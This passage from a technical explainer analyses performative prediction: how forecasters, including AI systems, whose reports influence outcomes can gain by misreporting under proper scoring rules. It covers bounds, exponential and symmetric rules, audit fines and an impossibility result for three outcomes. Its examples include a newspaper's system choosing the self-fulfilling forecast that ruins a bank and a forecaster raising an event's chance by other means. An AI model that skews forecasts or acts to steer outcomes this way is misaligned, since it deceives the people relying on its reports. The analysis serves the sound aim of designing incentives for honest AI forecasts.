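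and let f(x) = 0.8 for all higher reports. The only truthful report is 80%, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic rule. A report of 0% makes the real chance 2.4% and earns 0.952, more than any other report. It is wrong by only 2.4 points, but it is 80 points from the truthful report, and an event that would have been likely after a truthful forecast now almost never happens.

### Simulations with two outcomes

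Oesterheld and colleagues tested the bounds on simple simulated responses. With two outcomes they used straight lines,

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

with a slope α between 0 and 1, so that L = α. For each slope and fixed point they computed the best report, then recorded the largest errors across all fixed points. The bounds turned out to be tight for slopes up to 0.5, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. At steeper slopes the largest inaccuracy fell.

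A formula explains this pattern for the quadratic rule. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, solved the equivalent problem for squared error and a linear response. For slopes from 0 up to 0.5, their solution places the best report

(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)

times as far from 50% as the truthful report, unless that would take it past 0% or 100%, where it stops. With α = 0.2 the factor is 4/3, which turns a truthful 80% into 90%. From a slope of 0.5 upwards, the forecaster reports 0% or 100% for any truthful report other than 50%. The table shows the fixed point that produces the largest error at each slope:

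| Slope | Truthful report | Best report | Resulting chance | Error (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.4% | 100% | 95% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 87.5% | 100% | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 100% | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 80% | 20 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 10 | 40 |

Where the truthful report is 50%, every report ties with 100% at a slope of 0.5, but only 0% does at steeper slopes. The error shrinks at steep slopes because the forecaster can't report more than 100% and has more power to bring the real chance close to that report.

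The simulations left out negative slopes, which describe self-defeating forecasts such as a forecast of light traffic. Suppose the chance that a road stays clear is 68% after a forecast of 50%, and each point added to the forecast lowers the real chance by 0.4 points. The truthful report is about 62.9%, but the best report under the quadratic rule is 60%, which makes the real chance 64%. The forecaster understates the chance because a higher forecast would move the real chance closer to 50%. The formulas of Tsoy and colleagues imply that the error under the quadratic rule is at most about 6.7 points for any linear response with a negative slope, whereas it can reach 25 points with a positive slope.

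### Simulations with five outcomes

For five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses and scored reports with the quadratic rule. For each response they drew five distributions uniformly at random, one for each outcome. The first distribution holds if the forecaster reports certainty in the first outcome, the second if it reports certainty in the second, and so on. Any other report produces a mixture of the five distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished within 120 seconds, which left 948:

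| Straight-line distance | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From report to resulting distribution | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From report to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

An inaccuracy of 0.1 could mean a report that is seven percentage points too high for one outcome, seven too low for another, and correct for the other three. A quarter of the responses led to inaccuracies of at least 0.138.

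Here, the bound of 0.894L exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average, mostly because it allows for the most extreme possible report. The bound L‖p − u‖, which uses the report's actual distance from uniform, exceeded the inaccuracy by only 0.064 on average.

The principal can use the tighter bound once she has the report. If the forecaster reports (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15) and the principal knows that L is at most 0.5, the inaccuracy is at most about 0.061. Under the quadratic rule, the upper bound on inaccuracy is therefore lower for a cautious report than for a confident one.

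Inaccuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from uniform (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). The principal can therefore learn fairly little about the error in a typical case from L alone.

### What linear responses can show about real forecasters

The two-outcome simulations show that the worst case can occur. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster with an influence of only 0.2 can have reason to misreport by ten points. A single example proves this, even if it is artificial, so no better analysis of the rule could lower that figure.

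The five-outcome averages are weaker evidence because they depend on how the researchers drew the responses, and nobody has shown that the responses of real publics resemble mixtures of five random distributions. Drawing responses with more fixed points near the corners would probably have produced larger errors. The 52 unfinished runs may also differ from the rest, because finding the best report is harder when strong influence creates several local optima. The time limit may therefore have removed some of the more manipulable cases.

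Linear responses also exclude sudden jumps like the one in the Covid example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such jumps as common when decision-makers act on thresholds. Theorem 3 doesn't apply at a jump, and a very steep response makes L so large that its error bound may be uninformative. Curved responses cause a milder problem, since L is the slope at the steepest point and the forecaster may report where the response is flatter. For the bank, L is about 1.245, which gives an error bound of 62 points under the quadratic rule. The slope at the best report of 100% is 0.265, which would give a bound of 13 points, and the actual error is 5.4 points.

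A single forecast may have little influence, but *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that an AI system's influence could build up over many forecasts. The simulations score one forecast at a time, so they don't measure this effect.

They also assume a forecaster that knows the response and finds the best report exactly, which a trained system may not do. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a language model on questions about news events that had already resolved, so its forecasts couldn't affect the answers. The experiment compared five strictly proper rules as rewards, using the same data, training steps and starting model. In theory all five reward the same truthful report, but the trained forecasters differed. Training with the logarithmic rule gave the best calibration, and training with the Brier score gave the best Brier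 score. So a scoring rule can affect a real system's errors through training as well as through the incentive to misreport, and Theorem 3 limits only the errors from that incentive.

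## How can nearly truthful reports be elicited for two outcomes?

With two outcomes, Theorem 3 limits the error in a reported probability x to L|g(x)|/g′(x), the influence bound times the ratio of the forecaster's stake to the curvature. To reduce this limit to L/K for a large K, the principal needs a function g whose slope is at least K times its absolute value at every report from 0% to 100%. The exponential function g(x) = e^(Kx) meets this condition because its slope is Ke^(Kx), which makes the ratio 1/K everywhere.

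Oesterheld and colleagues use this *exponential rule* to prove their Theorem 5, which states that for any influence bound L and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a scoring rule for two outcomes under which every best report has inaccuracy at most ε. The principal needs to know only L about the response.

The general formula for proper rules turns g into payments. A forecaster who reports x receives

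- e^(Kx)(1 + 1/K − x) if the event happens, and
- e^(Kx)(1/K − x) if it doesn't.

In the earlier example of the event with an 80% chance, f(x) = 0.8 + 0.2(x − 0.8). With K = 20, the expected payment is e^(20x)(0.69 − 0.8x), which is largest at x = 0.8125. The forecaster therefore reports 81.25%, and the real chance is 80.25%. The error is one percentage point, exactly L/K, compared with eight points under the quadratic rule. The forecaster still gains by exaggerating, but expects only about 2.7% more than from a truthful report. Reporting 90%, the best report under the quadratic rule, would now bring an expected loss more than four times as large as the expected payment for a truthful report.

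*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* uses a comparison with trading that helps explain why the rule works. Suppose the forecaster can buy securities that pay $1 if the event happens, at prices that rise as it buys. Reporting x is equivalent to buying every security offered at prices up to x. A forecaster with no influence stops when the price reaches its own probability. A forecaster with influence keeps buying at a small loss, because each purchase makes the event more likely and so raises the value of the securities it already holds. Here g(x) is the number of securities held, and g′(x) is the rate at which new ones come on sale as the price rises. The exponential rule puts so many new securities on sale at each price that existing holdings are always comparatively small. With K = 20, they never exceed the number that would come on sale over the next five cents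 of price at the current rate. Pushing the price up therefore soon costs more than it adds to the value of those holdings.

The limit of L/K also holds when f has kinks, where it has no derivative, because the argument requires only that a small change in the report moves the real chance by at most L times that change. If the principal guesses L too low, the largest possible error grows in proportion, so it doubles if L is twice her guess.

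In straight-line distance, the limit is √2·L/K. The principal can therefore guarantee an inaccuracy of at most ε by choosing

K = √2·L/ε.

Oesterheld and colleagues print K = L/(√2·ε), which by their own bound guarantees only 2ε. Their value of K for the distance to the fixed point has a similar error and should be √2·L/((1 − L)ε). Neither error affects the theorem, because the principal can make K arbitrarily large.

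### The price of accuracy

The exponential rule penalizes the same error very differently at different probabilities. With K = 20, a misreport at 75% costs e^10 times as much as the same misreport at 25%, or about 22,000 times. Suppose the principal scales the payments so that a forecaster with no influence loses one dollar, on average, by reporting 55% for an event with a 50% chance. The same five-point exaggeration then costs:

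| True chance | Expected cost of overstating it by five points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 cents |
| 25% | 0.7 cents |
| 50% | $1 |
| 75% | $148 |
| 90% | $2,981 |

These amounts would be hard to use with a human forecaster. At 25%, less than a cent depends on the answer, so a forecaster has no reason to spend an afternoon checking it. A forecaster who reports 100% and is wrong owes about $418,500. To ensure that the forecaster never owed her money, the principal would have to pay a flat fee of that size before asking the question. The theory also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment, but few people would think that way about a possible loss of $400,000. Oesterheld and colleagues call it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half.

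Training a model involves no payments, but the unevenness still matters. Each training example changes the reported probability in proportion to g′(x) times the gap between the report and what happened. With K = 20, the change is about 22,000 times larger at a report of 75% than at a report of 25% with the same gap. A step size small enough to keep the high reports stable would leave the low ones almost unchanged, so a model that wrongly gave likely events a 25% chance would correct this extremely slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues expect a model trained this way to predict much worse near one half than near two thirds, and with K = 20 the penalties at those two probabilities already differ by a factor of 28.

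Part of this price comes from the particular rule. The exponential rule starts with a small stake at 0% and lets it grow all the way to 100%. A symmetric rule can start from no stake at 50% and let it grow in both directions:

g(x) = (e^(K(x − 1/2)) − e^(−K(x − 1/2)))/2.

This function is the hyperbolic sine of K(x − 1/2). The ratio g/g′ is its hyperbolic tangent divided by K, which always lies between −1/K and 1/K, so Theorem 3 gives the same limit of L/K on the error. But the penalties now vary only between the middle and the edges. The table compares the two rules for an influence bound of 0.2:

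| K | Largest error (points) | Exponential rule: penalty at 75% relative to 25% | Symmetric rule: penalty at 75% relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 148 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 22,000 | 74 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 485 million | 11,000 |

(The penalties here are for very small errors, which cost an amount proportional to the curvature.)

Moderate accuracy is therefore practical. At this influence bound, the logarithmic rule allows errors of up to about 4.5 points and the quadratic rule up to ten. The symmetric rule with K = 10 lowers the limit to two points, and its penalties vary by a factor of only six across the middle half of the range. I think a principal with a binary question and a believable estimate of L should seriously consider this option. Very fine accuracy is less practical, because each halving of the error squares the factor for the exponential rule and more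 than squares it for the symmetric rule.

### Every very accurate rule has uneven penalties

Theorem 6 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that no cleverer choice of g avoids this growth. Suppose a proper rule keeps the error in the reported probability below ε for every response with influence bound L. Choose a range of probabilities from a to b, with a at least 3ε and b at most 1 − 4ε, and consider what it costs to overstate the true chance by 4ε/(L + 1) at each point in that range. The highest of these costs is at least

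(L/(2L + 6)) · (3(L + 1)/(L + 3))^((L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2)

times the lowest. Since ε appears in the denominator of the exponent, the factor grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. For a fixed tolerance, it also grows exponentially in L.

For example, suppose L = 1 and the principal demands errors below half a percentage point. Between 25% and 75%, the formula gives (1/8) × 1.5^22.5, or about 1,100. Under any rule this accurate, the penalty for a one-point exaggeration must be at least 1,100 times as large at some probability in that range as at another. The range excludes probabilities near 0% and 100%, so the unevenness isn't due to the special difficulty of forecasting very rare or nearly certain events.

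The proof uses self-defeating forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has a positive stake in the event at a probability p₀, and the event's real chance is p₀ when the report is p₀ but falls as steeply as the influence bound allows as the report rises. Each point added to the report then lowers the real chance by L points, so p₀ is the only truthful report. A report at distance d from p₀ differs from the real chance by (L + 1)d, so an error of at most ε requires the best report to lie within δ = ε/(L + 1) of p₀.

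Suppose the forecaster considers a report that is lower by 2δ. This would raise the real chance by 2Lδ, which is attractive to someone with a stake in the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the rule can still make the lower report unattractive, as it must, only if the stake at the best report exceeds the stake at the lower report by a fraction of at least 2L/(L + 3).

The same argument applies wherever the principal places p₀, because the rule has to work for every response. The stake must therefore keep growing by at least this fraction, which makes its growth exponential. In the example with L = 1, the fraction is one half, and the proof guarantees that much growth over every 4δ, which is one percentage point. The proof loses some of this growth in rounding at the ends of the range and in going from stakes to costs, which leaves the factor of 1,100. Where the stake is negative,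 the mirror-image argument shows that its size must grow in the other direction. The proof uses only the half of the range in which the stake keeps one sign. This fits the symmetric rule, which has to build up its stake over half the distance.

Theorem 6 is a weak guide to what a principal must accept in ordinary cases. For the 80% event, with L = 0.2 and a tolerance of one point, the formula gives a minimum ratio of highest to lowest cost of about 0.06. That ratio can never be below 1, so the theorem imposes no restriction here. At an influence bound of 0.2, it restricts rules between 25% and 75% only when the tolerance is below about a quarter of a point. The minimum is also far below what the known rules need. For L = 1 and a tolerance of half a point, it is 1,100, while the exponential rule has a factor of e^100, about 10^43, and the symmetric rule has one of about 10^22. The theorem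 leaves open whether another rule could have a factor between 1,100 and 10^22.

### Which truthful report the rule favours

A forecaster whose report is nearly truthful can still prefer one outcome to the other. At a fixed point the expected payment is G(x), which for the exponential rule is e^(Kx)/K and rises with x. So if there are several truthful reports, the forecaster prefers the one that makes the event most likely.

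For the bank with truthful forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, the exponential rule with K = 20 leads the newspaper's system to print a 95.1% chance of a run, which makes the real chance 92.8%. The error is only 2.3 points, but the system has picked the forecast that ruins the bank. The symmetric rule scores the truthful forecasts of 10% and 90% equally, and the best report under it is again about 95%.

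The newspaper can instead apply the exponential rule to the event that no run happens. The system then reports a 7.6% chance of a run, and the real chance is 9.2%. Adding a bonus to the quadratic rule also steered the system towards the lower fixed point, but it left an error of about 5.7 points, compared with about 1.5 points here. Both methods require the newspaper to know which outcome it prefers. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that, for either of two outcomes, some strictly proper rule gives a higher expected score to whichever truthful report makes that outcome more likely.

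A principal may have no such preference, or may prefer an outcome that the forecaster shouldn't be pursuing. Oesterheld and colleagues count the forecaster's preference as a drawback because it is a strong incentive other than honest prediction, even though the two are compatible. The theory also assumes that the forecaster can affect the event only through its report. On the dollar scale used above, a forecaster who reports 80% gains about $81 for each percentage point it adds to the event's chance by other means, such as phoning a depositor. It could do this and still report accurately.

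If L is below 1, there is only one truthful report, so the preference between fixed points disappears. By Theorem 5, the principal can then also keep the best report as close as she likes to that fixed point, but the penalties this requires become absurdly uneven as L approaches 1. The previous section described a response with L = 0.97 for which 80% was the only truthful report, although the quadratic rule led the forecaster to report 0%. Under the reversed exponential rule, the best report comes within five points of 80% only if K is at least about 647. The penalty for a small error at 25% would then be more than 10^140 times the penalty at 75%.

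### Fining forecasters who misreport

A principal could also keep the same scoring rule and punish false reports directly. Alan Chan studies this option in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. For example, a financial institution that publishes a misleading figure might have to hand over internal documents that could show what it believed.

In Chan's model, an event has probability p before anyone forecasts it, and a forecast x changes this in one of two ways:

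- Under *drift*, the chance moves a fraction α of the way from p towards x. The 80% event is a case of drift with α = 0.2.
- Under *reversion*, confident forecasts push the chance towards 50%. The new chance is a weighted average of 50% and p, with a weight of 4(x − 0.5)² on 50%.

An audit is more likely to catch a misreport the farther x is from p, and a forecaster who is caught pays a fine c.

Chan proves that no fine, however large, makes exact truthfulness optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. Fines fail for the same reason that properness alone does. Near the truth, the chance of being caught, like the penalty for inaccuracy, grows only with the square of the misreport, so a small enough misreport leaves the forecaster better off. 50% is an exception because Chan's rules treat the two outcomes symmetrically, so the forecaster has no stake in the outcome at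 that report. The exponential rule isn't symmetric and gives the forecaster a positive stake at every report.

Large fines do bring the report close to p. For the quadratic rule (in the Brier form), drift, and a chance of being caught equal to (q/2)(x − p)², Chan finds that the best report is

x = p + α(2p − 1)/(qc + 2 − 4α),

cut off at 0% and 100%. The formula holds when the fine is large enough to make the denominator positive. With no fine, it gives 90% for the 80% event, as before. Let q be 2, so that a ten-point misreport has a 1% chance of being caught. A fine of 5.4 then brings the report down to 81%. For comparison, 1 is the most that the outcome alone can change the forecaster's score under this rule. The audit thus achieves about the same accuracy as the exponential rule with K = 20, without enormous differences between penalties.

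To make exact truthfulness optimal, Chan gives up strict properness and pays the forecaster a fixed amount regardless of its report or the outcome. The forecaster then has no stake in the outcome, and it avoids the fine by reporting p. Its only incentive to be accurate comes from the audit, and that incentive is weak against small errors if auditors catch a ten-point misreport only once in a hundred times.

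The audit also requires much more knowledge than an influence bound does. The chance of being caught has to depend on the distance between the report and p. Chan acknowledges that this assumes some knowledge of p, since a false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one. An auditor who can read the forecaster's own records doesn't have to work out p, which makes the scheme more realistic for a bank or a ministry. Chan sees no clear way to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer can easily subtract one from a model's training reward, but would first need to find out what the model believed. Oesterheld and colleagues mention research on extracting a model's knowledge without relying on its incentive to report honestly, and a reliable method could take the place of subpoenaing records.

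Chan judges a report against p, the probability before the forecast. Under drift, p is also the fixed point, because a forecast of p leaves the chance at p. Under reversion, the two differ. If p is 90%, a forecaster on a salary avoids the fine by publishing 90%, and the real chance falls to 64.4%. The report passes the audit but is wrong by more than 25 points. The fixed point is about 77.7%, and a forecaster who published that figure would risk a fine even though the forecast would be true once made. Under the exponential rule with K = 20 and no audit, the forecaster would report about 75.5% and the real chance would be about 79.6%. This four-point error is larger than the one in the drift example because the response is steeper.

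## Why does the two-outcome method fail for three outcomes?

Suppose a newspaper forecasts which of three candidates, A, B or C, will win an election, and pays its forecaster by the quadratic rule. If it prints chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, those are also the real chances. But some voters fear B, and they rally to A when B looks stronger than C. Each percentage point by which B's printed chance exceeds C's adds about 0.115 points to A's real chance and takes half of that from B and half from C. If C's printed chance exceeds B's, A's real chance falls at the same rate, and B and C gain equally. Voters don't react to A's printed chance.

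In symbols, let p₀ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), n = (2, −1, −1)/√6 and t = (0, 1, −1)/√2. Then

f(p) = p₀ + 0.2·(t·(p − p₀))·n.

The vectors n and t both have length 1 and are at right angles. A step along n raises A's chance at the expense of the other two equally, and a step along t shifts probability from C to B. The influence bound L is 0.2, and p₀ is the only truthful report. Here are four of the forecaster's options:

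| Printed chances (A, B, C) | Resulting chances | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.3750 |
| 52%, 24%, 24% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.3744 |
| 50.7%, 27.7%, 21.6% | 50.7%, 24.7%, 24.7% | 0.3767 |
| 51.4%, 30.3%, 18.3% | 51.4%, 24.3%, 24.3% | 0.3750 |

The third report is the best one available. It gives A's chance correctly and misstates the other two by three points each.

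A forecaster that reports the truth receives 0.625 if A wins and 0.125 if B or C wins, so it benefits from A winning but is indifferent between B and C. It misstates the split between B and C only because this helps A. The best report raises G(f(p)) by about 0.0035 and loses about 0.0018 to inaccuracy. Exaggerating A's own chance, as in the second row, loses score to inaccuracy without raising G(f(p)).

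The error is 0.0425 in straight-line distance. Theorem 3 limits the error to L‖g(p)‖/γ, which is 0.0434 at this report, so the forecaster is misreporting by almost as much as the theorem allows.

### Misreporting along a level curve

With two outcomes, misreports and the real probabilities can move only along the same line. The exponential rule therefore only has to penalize misreports along that line heavily relative to the stake.

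With three outcomes, the stake and the misreport can point in different directions. The *level curves* of G are the curves in the triangle along which G is constant. For the quadratic rule, they are circles around the centre, cut off where they meet the triangle's edges. The stake g(p) is always at right angles to the level curve through p. In the election, the stake at the truthful report points along n, while the forecaster misreports mainly along t, the direction of the level curve. The response then turns this sideways misreport into a change that moves the real probabilities outward, where G is higher.

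The penalty for a small misreport along a level curve depends on how much G curves in that direction. Calculus relates this to the shape of the level curve itself. Let p(s) trace a level curve at unit speed. Since G(p(s)) is constant, its derivative is zero:

g·p′ = 0.

Differentiating again gives

p′·(Dg p′) + g·p″ = 0.

The first term is the curvature of G in the direction of the level curve. In the second, p″ has length κ, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and it points towards the inside of the curve. The stake g points straight out, because G rises in that direction. So g·p″ equals −κ‖g‖, and

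curvature of G along the level curve = κ‖g‖.

*Characterizing Level-Set Families of Harmonic Functions* (Ding, 2018) proves the same identity for any twice continuously differentiable function of two variables whose gradient is never zero. For the quadratic rule at p₀, the stake has length 0.408 and the level curve is a circle of radius 0.204, so its curvature κ is about 4.9. Multiplying the stake's length by κ gives 2, which is the curvature of the quadratic rule in every direction.

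The identity puts a floor under the ratio in Theorem 3. There, γ is the curvature of G in the direction where G curves least, so it can't exceed κ‖g‖. Dividing ‖g‖ by γ therefore gives at least 1/κ, which is the curve's *radius of curvature*, the radius of the circle that fits it most closely at that point:

‖g(p)‖/γ ≥ 1/κ.

Making the bowl steeper increases the forecaster's stake and the penalty along the level curve by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. To reduce the ratio, the principal has to make the level curves bend more sharply.

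### Why some level curve must be nearly straight

No choice of G makes its level curves bend sharply everywhere. Draw a circle of radius r around the centre of the triangle, small enough to fit inside, and let p be the point on it where G is largest. Since G is convex, it is no larger than G(p) anywhere within the circle. The level curve through p therefore touches the circle at p but never enters it. If the curve bent more sharply than the circle at p, it would enter the circle. Its radius of curvature there is therefore at least r, and so is the ratio ‖g‖/γ.

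The largest circle that fits in the triangle has radius √6/6, or about 0.41. For any smooth, strictly proper rule the principal chooses, some reports have a ratio as close to 0.41 as we like, or higher. With L = 0.2, she can't use Theorem 3 to guarantee an error below about 0.082 across all reports. For example, moving 5.8 percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of that size.

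Oesterheld and colleagues begin their impossibility proof with a circle of half this radius, which leaves space around it for the rest of the construction.

The choice of rule affects where the level curve touches the circle. A principal can therefore protect some reports very well if she accepts weak protection for others. With two outcomes she doesn't need this compromise, because a level "curve" is one or two separate points and the forecaster can't move along it.

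Adding more outcomes doesn't help. The reports that give zero probability to all but three particular outcomes form a triangle the same size as in the three-outcome case, and the same argument applies to G on that triangle. Letting the report move in more directions can't reduce the measured stake or increase the least curvature.

### Attempts to repair the method

Oesterheld and colleagues at first expected versions of their two-outcome results to hold for more outcomes, as they wrote in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. Several did: Theorem 3, for example, holds for any number. But the obvious ways of extending the exponential rule all fail. The table shows the best report in the election under six rules, including four attempted repairs:

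| Rule | Best report (A, B, C) | Resulting chances | Straight-line error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 50.7%, 27.7%, 21.6% | 50.7%, 24.7%, 24.7% | 0.043 |
| Logarithmic | 50.3%, 26.9%, 22.8% | 50.5%, 24.8%, 24.8% | 0.029 |
| Exponential in A's chance, K = 20 | 54.7%, 45.3%, 0% | 55.2%, 22.4%, 22.4% | 0.321 |
| Sum of three exponentials, K = 20 | 54.8%, 40.9%, 4.3% | 54.2%, 22.9%, 22.9% | 0.259 |
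| Exponential of the quadratic, K = 100 | 50.1%, 27.8%, 22.1% | 50.6%, 24.7%, 24.7% | 0.040 |
| Stretched quadratic | 50.1%, 25.3%, 24.7% | 50.1%, 25.0%, 25.0% | 0.004 |

The first repair treats the question as if it had two outcomes, "A wins" and "A loses", and applies the exponential rule to the first. This keeps A's printed chance within about 0.6 percentage points of the real one. However, the payment doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability between B and C, so the forecaster can misstate that split without being paid less. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Here the forecaster gives C a 0% chance of winning, although C's real chance is 22%.

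One possible rule uses all three probabilities, setting G(q) to the sum of e^(Kqᵢ) over the outcomes, divided by K. This rule is strictly proper and treats the candidates alike, but its error in the election is about six times that of the quadratic rule.

The two-outcome method fails because it penalizes errors in small probabilities very little compared with the stake it creates in large ones. With K = 20 and a report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three slopes are e¹⁰, e⁶ and e⁴, or about 22,026, 403 and 55. Subtracting their average, so that they sum to zero, leaves a stake of length 17,800. In the direction that shifts probability between the second and third outcomes, the curvature is 20 × (403 + 55)/2, or about 4,580. Dividing the stake by this curvature gives 3.9, so the ratio in Theorem 3 is at least that large. The quadratic rule's ratio at the same report is 0.22.

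Increasing K makes this worse, because the stake depends mostly on the largest probability, while the curvature in this direction depends mostly on the two smaller ones. At K = 40, the ratio at the same report is about 120.

### Steeper bowls with the same level curves

A more careful repair starts from the quadratic rule, which has no such imbalance, and replaces its function ‖q‖² with G(q) = e^(K‖q‖²). The level curves are still circles around the centre, but G rises much faster from one circle to the next.

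This works well when the misreport points across the level curves. Suppose the voters react to A's printed chance instead of to the split, so that

f(p) = p₀ + 0.2·(n·(p − p₀))·n.

This is close to the two-outcome case. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster exaggerates A's chance, with a straight-line error of 0.054. With the exponential of the quadratic and K = 100, the error falls to 0.004.

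In the original election, the same change reduces the error only from 0.043 to 0.040, and the error never falls below about 0.040 however large K is. The curvature identity explains why. Replacing G by an increasing function φ(G) multiplies both the stake and the curvature along the level curve by φ′(G), since the curve hasn't changed. The extra curvature from φ being convex acts only across the level curves. This small improvement also has a large drawback for the principal, because with K = 100 the penalty for a small sideways misreport is about 10²⁷ times as large near a corner of the triangle as at p₀.

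### Level curves of a different shape

The last repair in the table changes the level curves. Since the forecaster misstates the split between B and C, the principal can charge ten times as much for errors in that direction by choosing

G(q) = ‖q‖² + 4.5(q₂ − q₃)².

The level curves become ellipses, and at p₀ the radius of curvature shrinks from 0.204 to 0.020. The forecaster now misstates the chances of B and C by only 0.3 points. If the principal knew that voters responded only this way, she could reduce the error further by stretching the bowl more.

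But she doesn't know f, and the same rule does very badly when voters respond differently. Suppose the truthful forecast is 33.3% for A, 47.8% for B and 18.9% for C. Each point added to A's printed chance now shifts about 0.17 points of real probability from C to B, perhaps because some of C's supporters turn to B when A looks strong. The influence bound is again 0.2.

The stretched rule gives the forecaster a large stake in B beating C and a comparatively small penalty for misstating A's chance. The forecaster reports 63.9% for A, 36.1% for B and 0% for C, while the real chances are 33.3%, 53.1% and 13.6%. It reports nearly double A's real chance in order to shift about five percentage points of real probability from C to B. The straight-line error is 0.375, compared with 0.043 under the ordinary quadratic rule.

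On an ellipse, the ends of the long axis bend sharply and the sides are nearly flat. In the first election the truthful report lies at a sharply bent point, and in the second it lies on a flat side, where the radius of curvature is 2.04. A principal who knew which responses to expect could put the flat sides where they would do little harm, but she can't work out where that is from an influence bound alone.

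The logarithmic rule also does better than the quadratic rule in the first election, but its level curves have flat stretches too. At the report (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) discussed earlier, where the rule's ratio is about 1.58, the level curve runs almost parallel to the edge of the triangle.

### A large bound does not prove a large error

The curvature argument shows that the principal can't make the upper limit on the error in Theorem 3 small at every report. It doesn't yet show that a forecaster will make large errors, because the real error may be much smaller than the limit.

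Suppose, for example, that a forecaster is scored with the logarithmic rule, the truthful report is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), and L = 0.2. Suppose also that overstating the first outcome's probability relative to the second's lowers the chance of the third until it reaches zero. Multiplying L by the ratio at the truthful report would give an error of up to 0.316. In fact the forecaster reports 54.3%, 45.7% and 0%, while the real chances are 50%, 50% and 0%, so the error is 0.061. The forecaster stops there because the third outcome started with only a 1% chance, and further misreporting gains nothing once that chance is zero.

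Theorem 3 also applies only to the report that the forecaster chooses. A flat stretch of a level curve matters only if some response within the influence bound leads the forecaster to report there. Instead of reporting near the flat stretch, the forecaster might always prefer a report far away in the triangle that happens to be accurate. Checking slopes and curvatures at one point can't rule this out, because the forecaster compares all possible reports.

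The argument also has a gap for rules that aren't smooth. A proper scoring rule can come from a bowl with creases, where the slope jumps and neither g nor κ has a single value. Theorem 3 doesn't cover a best report on a crease, and the argument about the circle doesn't apply if the level curve has a corner where it touches the circle. I don't expect creases to help much, since a curve that turns at its corners must be straighter in between. But a principal could try to place the corners wherever they are needed, and the curvature argument doesn't show whether that would work.

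A proof that errors are unavoidable must cover every proper rule, creased or smooth. For any such rule, it must construct a response within the influence bound under which some false report scores higher than every nearly truthful one. Theorem 7 of Oesterheld and colleagues does this, using a response much like the one in the election example.

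## What does the impossibility theorem prove?

Theorem 7 of Oesterheld and colleagues sets a minimum on the forecaster's worst-case error when there are three outcomes. For every influence bound L, there is an error ε > 0 that applies to all strictly proper scoring rules. Whichever of these rules the principal chooses, some response with influence bound L makes every performatively optimal report inaccurate by more than ε.

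Since ε depends only on L, the principal can't get below it by choosing a better rule. The response comes last and can depend on the rule, so different rules may fail for different responses. With two outcomes, the principal can choose any ε first and then find a rule that achieves it against every response.

If the response came first, the principal could sometimes make the truth exactly optimal. Suppose that L is below one half and she already knows the truthful report p*. As with the 80% event, she can then cancel the forecaster's stake at that report. Under the quadratic rule, she deducts 2p*ᵢ whenever outcome i occurs, and apart from a constant the expected payment becomes

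‖f(p) − p*‖² − ‖p − f(p)‖².

The first distance is at most L‖p − p*‖ and the second is at least (1 − L)‖p − p*‖. If L is below one half, this expression is therefore zero at p* and negative for every other report. In the election between A, B and C, where the truthful chances were 50%, 25% and 25%, she would deduct 1 if A won and 0.5 if B or C won. Theorem 7, however, is about a principal who knows only L.

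### Why the rule must be strictly proper

The theorem as printed is slightly too broad because it covers every proper rule. A rule that pays the same amount whatever the report and outcome is proper, and it makes every report optimal, including the truthful one. Boeken and colleagues exclude constant rules from their own analysis for this reason. Oesterheld and colleagues refer to strictly proper rules when they introduce the theorem, and their proof assumes that G is strictly convex.

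Constant payments aren't the only exception, although the paper mentions no others. Suppose a forecaster that gives A at least a 99.9% chance of winning receives 0.001 if A wins and loses 0.999 otherwise, while all other reports pay nothing. This rule is proper, since the bet is worth taking only if A's real chance is at least 99.9%. There are two cases:

- Some report of 99.9% or more raises A's real chance above 99.9%. The forecaster then makes such a report, and both the report and the real distribution lie in the same tiny corner of the triangle, within 0.0015 of each other.
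- No report does this. The forecaster then can't earn more than zero, and a truthful report earns exactly zero, so it is among the best reports.

There is therefore always an optimal report that is accurate to within 0.0015. For L = 0.2, this error is below the theorem's minimum of about 0.0024. But the rule achieves this only because the forecaster is indifferent between all reports below 99.9%. Adding a small multiple of the quadratic rule would make the rule strictly proper, but it would also bring back the quadratic rule's errors in the election. These exceptions don't help a principal who wants information from the forecast.

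### Finding a nearly straight piece of level curve

The proof starts from an arbitrary strictly convex G and constructs a response for which G fails to elicit a truthful forecast. We can follow the steps in the election example, using the quadratic rule and setting L = 1 so that the numbers are large enough to see.

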